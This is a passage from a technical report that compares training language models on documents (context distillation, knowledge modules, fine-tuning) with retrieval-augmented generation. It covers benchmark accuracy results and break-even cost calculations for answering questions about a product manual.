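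The models in that experiment were trained only to continue articles, not to answer questions. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, used models of similar size but trained them with context distillation, which they call prompt distillation. They tested the models on Squadshifts, which has four sets of questions about Amazon reviews, Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles and Reddit posts. Each set had 1,000 questions about roughly 200 documents. A larger model reworded the questions so that they made sense without the document, which also made the right document easier to find.

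The model being trained wrote 30 practice questions for each test question, working only from the documents, and answered them with the document in its prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same practice questions but trained only on the answer tokens, not on the teacher's probabilities. For RAG, the researchers put the seven best matches into the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, graded by a language model.

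| | Amazon | Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 69.8 |
| Prompt distillation | 86.1 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 79.5 |
| RAG, keyword search | 82.4 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 69.2 |
| RAG, embedding search | 86.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 78.6 |
| Correct document in the prompt | 94.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 84.3 |
| Distillation and embedding search | 88.5 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 77.8 |

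Distillation scored 5 to 10 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. On the New York Times set, fine-tuning needed 200 practice questions per test question to reach 93.3%, about the same as distillation with 30. One reason is that the teacher gives probabilities for the next token even after a mistake, so a faulty practice answer does little harm. When Kujanpää and colleagues generated more varied and sometimes faulty answers, distillation improved and fine-tuning got worse.

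On Reddit, distillation was ten points ahead of keyword search, one point ahead of embedding search and five points behind prompting with the correct document. Many Reddit posts ask for help in similar ways, so the search often confused them. A larger distillation run, with 200 practice questions per test question and some ordinary instruction-following examples, beat embedding search by 0.6 to 3.1 points on three of the four sets.

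Distillation was therefore about as accurate as good retrieval, but less accurate than prompting with the correct document. Without documents or training, the model scored 61% on Wikipedia, 38% on the New York Times and 21–22% on the other two sets. Distillation gave 88% to 93% of the improvement over these baselines that the correct document gave. But the collections were small, at 250,000 to 370,000 tokens each, and the adapters were very large (rank 1,024).

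RAG did better on HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from two paragraphs. The researchers trained the models on questions about one paragraph at a time, so the models never practised combining facts across paragraphs.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, no training | 53.0 | 43.5 | 28.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.9 | 68.8 | 51.8 |
| Prompt distillation | 73.7 | 73.4 | 59.1 |
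| RAG | 79.5 | 83.5 | 73.5 |
| Distillation and RAG | 82.1 | 87.0 | 76.9 |

RAG led distillation by 6 to 14 points, with the largest lead on the smallest model. Using both added about three points over RAG alone. RAG's lead fits the earlier evidence that models are poor at combining two facts from their weights. Practice questions that link paragraphs might have narrowed the gap.

### Knowledge modules

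In *Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation*, Caccia, Ansell and colleagues (2025) trained a separate rank-16 adapter, called a knowledge module, for each document. Their distillation method also trains the student to match the teacher's internal states, as in Cortex. They then trained one more adapter, the knowledge extractor, on questions with correct answers about other documents. The extractor helps the model use the contents of any module, much as PaST's skill vector does.

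The next table gives results for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model. QuALITY scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly about texts of around 5,000 tokens, and NarrativeQA scores measure word overlap for stories of around 60,000 tokens.

| | QuALITY | QuALITY, with extractor | NarrativeQA | NarrativeQA, with extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 27.8 | 39.3 | 12.5 | 20.9 |
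| Module | 39.0 | 59.1 | 27.3 | 33.8 |
| RAG | 41.0 | 62.2 | 28.2 | 36.7 |
| RAG and module | 41.1 | 66.3 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Whole document in the prompt | 46.0 | – | 38.0 | – |

The extractor raised the QuALITY score by 11.5 points even when the model had neither the document nor a module, so some of the gain comes from practice with the type of question. When both methods have an extractor, RAG leads the module by about three points on each test, and combining RAG, module and extractor gains another four points. Comparing a module and extractor (59.1) with plain RAG (41.0) would make training look far better than retrieval because only the module has an extractor.

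Without the extractor, adding a module to RAG made almost no difference on QuALITY and lowered the NarrativeQA score. On clinical reports for 20 invented patients, adding the patient's module to a prompt containing the report lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 75.3%. With an extractor trained on QuALITY, accuracy was 80.3% with the module and 79.3% without it, a difference of four questions out of 400.

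In these tests, each question was already matched to its document, so the software attached only that document's module and RAG searched only that document. Real use is harder when a question could concern several documents. *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (2026) confirms that accuracy collapses when the software adds several documents' adapters together.

### When the prompt is not the ceiling

The score a model gets with the text in its prompt is not always the best possible. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could look up single facts almost perfectly in a prompt of up to 7,000 invented drug measurements, about 195,000 tokens. It also made no mistakes on 1,000 facts that differed only in small details, such as the variant of a gene. But in a collection of 500 facts, it correctly answered only 6 of 19 questions that required two facts, such as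 the strength of the drug that acts on two named proteins.

Zahn and Chana propose storing each fact as a Knowledge Object, a record with a subject, a property and a value that software looks up by an exact key. A small model turns the question into a key, and a larger one answers from the record. This system got 15 of the 19 questions right. With so few questions, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 15% to 54% for the full prompt and from 57% to 91% for the records. The system found the right record only 80% of the time when users phrased a question in an unusual way.

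Near-identical facts are a bigger problem for search. Zahn and Chana made 40 documents in groups that differed mainly in one number, and embedding search ranked the right one first only 20% of the time. A dishwasher company with manuals for the H50, H55 and H60 could have the same problem, because the three pages on filter intervals would have similar embeddings. Training may not solve it, since new facts interfere most with similar ones. When Zahn and Chana trained a very small neural memory on 10 to 50 such facts, it memorised them all but could produce no more than 40% on request.

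Retrieved text can also distract the model. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that wrong passages retrieved by a search program lower accuracy more than randomly chosen ones, even when the correct passage is in the prompt. The difference grows with the number of passages in the prompt. On LOFT, a set of long-context tests, a model did better with a selection of the text than with all of it.

Some questions can only be answered by checking every document. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (2025) gives the example of finding the youngest candidate in a pile of CVs. A system that retrieves five passages can't answer unless the youngest candidate is among them. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that existing RAG methods scored at most 1.51 out of 100 on questions of this kind.

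RAG does worse on larger collections. In *CorpusQA* (2026), it scored 17.38 on questions about a million-token collection, while an agent that maintains a memory as it works scored 44.95. At four million tokens, RAG almost failed, but the agent still worked.

Retrieval's failures in these results don't show that training would succeed. A teacher that sees one manual at a time can't compare all 40, so its student wouldn't learn to do so. For filter intervals, the company would do better to extract the figure from each manual once and store the results in a table.

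### Using training and retrieval together

Training can make a model worse at using retrieved text. Kujanpää and colleagues found that a Llama model trained on raw documents scored 9 to 21 points lower than the untrained model when both used embedding search. Distillation avoided this drop, and with the same search the distilled model scored 0.6 to 2.2 points higher than the untrained one on three datasets and 0.8 points lower on Reddit.

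*ChipLingo* (2026), a paper on a model for chip-design software, reports that after training on the subject, the model answered from what it had learned and ignored retrieved passages. The remedy was to include retrieved passages in the practice questions. Some passages contained the answer. Others were irrelevant, so the model had to answer from memory, or incomplete, so it had to combine the passage with what it had learned.

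Kujanpää and colleagues tried a similar method with ordinary fine-tuning. They put two unrelated documents next to the correct one and omitted the correct one from 40% of the training examples. This raised the RAG score on Reddit from 78.6% to 82.4%, close to the 84.3% with the correct document. It brought little or no gain on the other three datasets, where search already worked well, and it lowered closed-book accuracy.

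Retrieval may add less once a model has learned the same material. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) tested retrieval from a collection of worked reasoning on a model whose developer had probably trained it on a similar collection. Retrieval still helped on competition problems in maths and programming, but on programming and science questions it did no better than having the model reason for longer. The researchers couldn't afford to retrain the model without the similar collection, so they couldn't measure how much that training mattered.

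The dishwasher company could sensibly train the model on information that rarely changes and retrieve the rest. The weights could hold the names of the parts, how the machines work and how to diagnose a fault, while the prompt supplies intervals, part numbers and prices. The gains from combining the methods support this split, though none of these experiments tested it directly. Xu and colleagues recommend RING only for fairly stable collections, and suggest adding outside documents where users need exact citations. The company should also train the model on cases in which a passage contradicts what it has learned. Otherwise, a model that learned a 400-hour interval may ignore a new page that gives 300.

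The table sorts the results by type of question.

| Type of question | What worked best | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Something the model already knew | No documents | 83.7% without documents, about six points less with RAG (*In RAG We Trust?*) |
| One fact in a small collection | The correct document in the prompt, with distillation and RAG close together behind it | Distillation was 4–9 points behind the correct document and within 3 points of embedding search (Kujanpää and colleagues). Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% of its open-book score. |
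| One fact in a large collection | Depends on the retriever and the documents | RING scored 35.1% and RAG 28.6–39.5% (Xu and colleagues). Active Reading matched the open document on Wikipedia but was 18 points behind on company filings (Lin and colleagues). |
| One fact among near-identical ones | All the facts in the prompt, or lookup by exact key | No mistakes on 1,000 similar facts in the prompt, but search found the right document 20% of the time in a set of 40 (Zahn and Chana) |
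| Two facts from different places | RAG with a distilled model | 82.1% for both, 79.5% for RAG and 73.7% for distillation (Kujanpää and colleagues) |
| Questions about one long document | RAG with a module and an extractor, or the whole document in the prompt | 66.3% for RAG and module, 62.2% for RAG and 59.1% for the module, all with an extractor (Caccia and colleagues). EntiGraph achieved 80% of RAG's gain. On QASPER, the best distilled model scored 0.558, against 0.764 with the paper in the prompt. |
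| Questions about a whole collection | An agent with a memory | 44.95 against 17.38 for RAG at a million tokens (*CorpusQA*), with no test of training |
| Details that often change | RAG | An edited document takes effect at once, while RING needs more training (Xu and colleagues) |

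## Cost per question and the point at which training pays

When a trained model and a model with retrieval answer about equally well, the company can choose by cost. It pays for training once, before the first question, and for prompts with every question. The two totals are equal after N questions:

N = F / s

F is the cost of making the study material and training on it, and s is the prompt cost saved on each question.

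Suppose internalising the 50,000-token manual costs $30, input tokens cost $3 per million, and cached tokens cost a tenth of that. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists these token prices for Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. The table compares training with the three alternatives.

| What training replaces | Tokens per question | Saved per question | Questions needed to recover $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole manual, uncached | 50,000 | $0.15 | 200 |
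| The whole manual, cached | 50,000 | $0.015 | 2,000 |
| Retrieved passages | 2,000 | $0.006 | 5,000 |

The $30 is plausible for a small model. If a teacher model answers 1,000 practice questions with the cached manual in its prompt, reading the manual costs $15. Answers of 300 tokens each add $4.50 at Sonnet 4's output price of $15 per million tokens. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a Cartridge for an 8-billion-weight model in about 30 minutes on eight chips. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, a study at the carmaker BMW, assume $23.72 an hour for an eight-chip cloud machine, so the training would cost about $12.

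More study material raises F quickly. At EntiGraph's rate, the manual would yield 17.5 million tokens of it. Generating them would cost $262 at Sonnet 4's output price, but less than $9 with Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model. Anthropic also halves its prices for work that can wait, which includes this. A company with its own chips can train at night, when they would otherwise be idle.

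If the trained model has to recall facts in writing before it answers, the extra output tokens reduce the saving. At $15 per million tokens, 200 extra tokens cost $0.003 per question, which halves the saving against retrieval and doubles the break-even point to 10,000 questions. With 400 extra tokens, training never pays for itself against retrieval, and with 1,000 it never pays for itself against the cached manual.

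### Current prices

Cached tokens cost a twentieth or a fortieth of the input price on most of the newest models. The next table repeats the calculation with prices from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The last three columns give the number of questions needed to recover $30.

| Model | Input / cached price per million tokens | Uncached manual | Cached manual | 2,000 retrieved tokens |
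|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $0.20 | 75 | 3,000 | 1,875 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $0.40 | 75 | 1,500 | 1,875 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $0.20 | 150 | 3,000 | 3,750 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $0.15 | 200 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $0.10 | 300 | 6,000 | 7,500 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.01 | 6,000 | 60,000 | 150,000 |

Gemini 4 Neon has the same input price as the first example, but its cheaper cache doubles the break-even point against the cached manual. On Claude Fable 5.2, reading the whole cached manual costs $0.01, less than the $0.016 for 2,000 new tokens. Retrieval can also have its own fees. OpenAI charges $2.50 per 1,000 calls to its file search, which brings retrieval on GPT-6.2 Sol to $0.0065 per question, compared with $0.005 for the cached manual. Some sources also charge for access, as Wu, Yang and colleagues note in *When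 Knowledge Is Not Free* (2026).

The table shows what a company would save if it could replace these models with equally good trained ones at the same token prices. It can't run context distillation on them itself because it doesn't have their weights, so in practice it would train an open-weight model. The fair comparison is then with the same model reading the manual or retrieved passages. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights on rented chips, Sturm and colleagues estimate $0.38 per million input tokens when the machine is fully busy and $6.45 when it serves only six users at a time. Recovering $30 through savings over retrieval would take about 39,000 questions at the lower price and 2,300 at the higher one.

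### Writing and keeping a cache

The cached prices above cover only reading. The company also pays to write the manual into the cache, and again each time the entry expires. If k questions arrive before it expires, the average cost per question is

(w + (k − 1) · r) / k

where w is the cost of writing the manual and r the cost of reading it. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cache entry that lasts an hour costs $0.20 to write and $0.005 to read.

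| Questions per cache write | Average cost per question | Questions needed to recover $30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.103 | 293 |
| 20 | $0.015 | 2,034 |
| 200 | $0.006 | 5,021 |

Training thus seems to pay for itself after fewer questions when people rarely consult the manual. But at one question a week, even 300 questions take almost six years.

For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google lists cache storage at $0.50 per million tokens per hour until the end of 2026, which is $0.025 an hour for the manual, or $18 a month. Each cached question saves about $0.034 compared with sending the whole manual, so the cache is worth keeping only above about 18 questions a day. The token and storage prices all double in January 2027, so that threshold will stay the same.

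### Document updates

Each new edition of the manual needs new training, so the company has to recover the $30 again before the next edition. The table gives the number of questions per day at which training pays for itself at Gemini 4 Neon's prices.

| New edition | Against the uncached manual | Against the cached manual | Against retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Every month | 7 | 133 | 167 |
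| Every week | 29 | 571 | 714 |
| Every day | 200 | 4,000 | 5,000 |

At 1,000 questions a day, training would cost less than retrieval if editions were more than five days apart. With monthly editions, the company would save only $2,190 a year in prompt costs and spend $360 a year on training. An hour or two of an engineer's time to test each new version could use up most of the difference.

The company could train less often by collecting corrections in the prompt. A 200-token list costs $0.0006 per question at Neon's price. The company would have to check that the model follows the list rather than its training.

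### What caching doesn't save

Customers of a model vendor don't see how much memory a cached prompt uses, but a company that runs its own model does. Eyuboglu and colleagues cite 84 GB for a Llama model with 70 billion weights to answer one question about a 128,000-token text, so the dishwasher manual would take about 33 GB. Technicians asking about the same machine can share one cached copy, but each manual needs its own. Internalising the text saves most here, since a Cartridge needs about a fortieth of the memory and a Doc-to-LoRA adapter needs even less.

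Caching also shortens the wait for an answer, except for the first technician to ask a question after the cache entry expires. A trained model avoids that wait too, but loses the advantage if it has to write a long chain of reasoning before answering.

Long prompts can also cost more per token. With Claude Haiku 5.5, every token costs five times as much once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards that limit. Reading one cached manual costs $0.0005. Two manuals and a question exceed the limit, so reading both manuals costs $0.005, ten times as much for twice the text. Forty manuals of this length would not fit in a window of one million tokens, though retrieval, like training, would solve that problem.

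The case for training is stronger for agents, because software usually sends the whole prompt again at every step. An agent that takes 20 steps to diagnose a fault reads the cached manual 20 times. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, those reads cost $0.10 per fault, so $30 of training pays for itself after 300 faults, compared with 6,000 single questions.

### Hosting the trained model

So far, a trained model has cost the same to run as an ordinary one. Often it doesn't, because few other customers use it and the company pays for the machine whether or not questions arrive. If h is the hosting charge per day and d the number of days between editions, the number of questions per day at which training pays becomes

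(F/d + h) / s

Sturm and colleagues list $1.70 an hour for hosting a fine-tuned GPT model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Hosting therefore costs $40.80 a day, more than the $30 that training costs in a month. At Gemini 4 Neon's cache price, the company would need to answer 5,440 questions a day to cover the hosting alone.

Adapters can share this cost because many can run on one copy of the base model. According to Fireworks AI's *Are there extra fees for serving fine-tuned models?*, a LoRA model needs a dedicated deployment, billed by the second of chip time, which can hold up to 100 adapters. One chip at an eighth of the BMW study's machine price costs $71 a day, the same as about 9,500 readings of the cached manual at Neon's price, or 95 per adapter if 100 adapters share the chip. This assumes the chip can run the model and keep up with all the questions.

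Some vendors have offered adapters without a hosting charge. Together AI launched a service running hundreds of adapters at the base model's price per token. An older Fireworks AI page describes a customer, Cresta, running thousands of adapters on one cluster. On Google Cloud, a tuned model costs the same as its base model through the global service and 1.5 times as much in a chosen region. For a 300-token answer at Neon's regional price, that surcharge is about $0.0025, or 30% of what training saves compared with the cached manual.

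Adapters also interfere with prompt caching. DigitalOcean points out that a cache entry made with one adapter can't serve a request that uses another. If every machine has its own adapter, the company's standing instructions need a separate cached copy for each adapter.

A company's vendor may also stop offering training. In May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. In July it extended the restriction to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running only until OpenAI retires their base models.

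### When errors cost more than tokens

In the BMW study, Sturm and colleagues also counted the cost of wrong answers. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion weights. They ran each model with fine-tuning, with RAG, with both, and with neither.

One of their two private datasets came from car manuals, split into 2,168 sections of about 107 tokens each. The other came from 3,456 internal reports on vehicle defects, full of abbreviations, part numbers and error codes. GPT-4o wrote question-answer pairs from each section or report, and also graded the models' answers. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 13,936 pairs for the manuals and 10,704 for the reports, and tested them on other pairs. The results for the defect reports cover only the two GPT models.

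They started from an existing measure, cost-of-pass, which is the expected cost of getting one correct answer. If each attempt costs G and succeeds with probability S, it equals G/S. Their extended version includes the people who use the system:

cost = (G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S))

V, set at $0.10, is the cost of a person checking the answer. H, set at $1, is the cost of a person finding the answer without the model. R is the probability that a user tries again after a wrong answer instead of doing the work by hand.

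If users never try again, R is zero and the formula reduces to G + V + H(1 − S). One percentage point of accuracy is then worth one cent per question. Reading the cached manual on Sonnet 5.5 costs half a cent, which is the value of half a point of accuracy.

RAG had the highest token costs but the lowest total cost, because it needed far less human work. An untrained GPT-4o was also cheaper overall than the untrained 3-billion-weight Llama, despite its higher token price. On the defect reports, the untrained model cost $1.43 per answer, more than the $1 for doing the work by hand. By the formula, a model costs more than manual work whenever S is below (G + V)/H, whatever the value of R. Because the token costs were so small, the model must have been right less than about 10% of the time.

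Fine-tuning did shorten the answers. GPT-4o averaged 166 tokens per answer about the manuals on its own, 55 with RAG and 26 after fine-tuning. But at the study's prices, this matters little next to the cost of hosting. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the manual questions would cost about $13, and hosting it would cost $286 a week. The fine-tuned model would save about a third of a cent per question compared with RAG, so it would need to answer about 88,000 questions a week to become cheaper on tokens and hosting alone.

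The study is weaker evidence about context distillation, because it fine-tuned the models with ordinary training on question-and-answer pairs, making one pass through the data for the GPT models and two for the Llama models. Kujanpää and colleagues found that distillation beat this kind of training by 5 to 10 points on single-document questions, which the formula would value at 5 to 10 cents per question. The test also suited retrieval, since GPT-4o wrote every question from a single section or report that the search could find. On the other hand, the formula charges the same $0.10 for checking every answer, although a technician can check a RAG answer against the retrieved page but has to look up the page to check an answer from the weights.

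The break-even formula can include accuracy as well. If the trained model is more accurate than the alternative by a, measured as a fraction, and users don't try again, training pays after

F / (s + H · a)

questions, before hosting. Against retrieval at $3 per million tokens, s is $0.006. A trained model that is one point more accurate recovers its $30 after 1,875 questions instead of 5,000. One that is one point less accurate never does, since each question costs a cent more in human work and saves only 0.6 cents in tokens.
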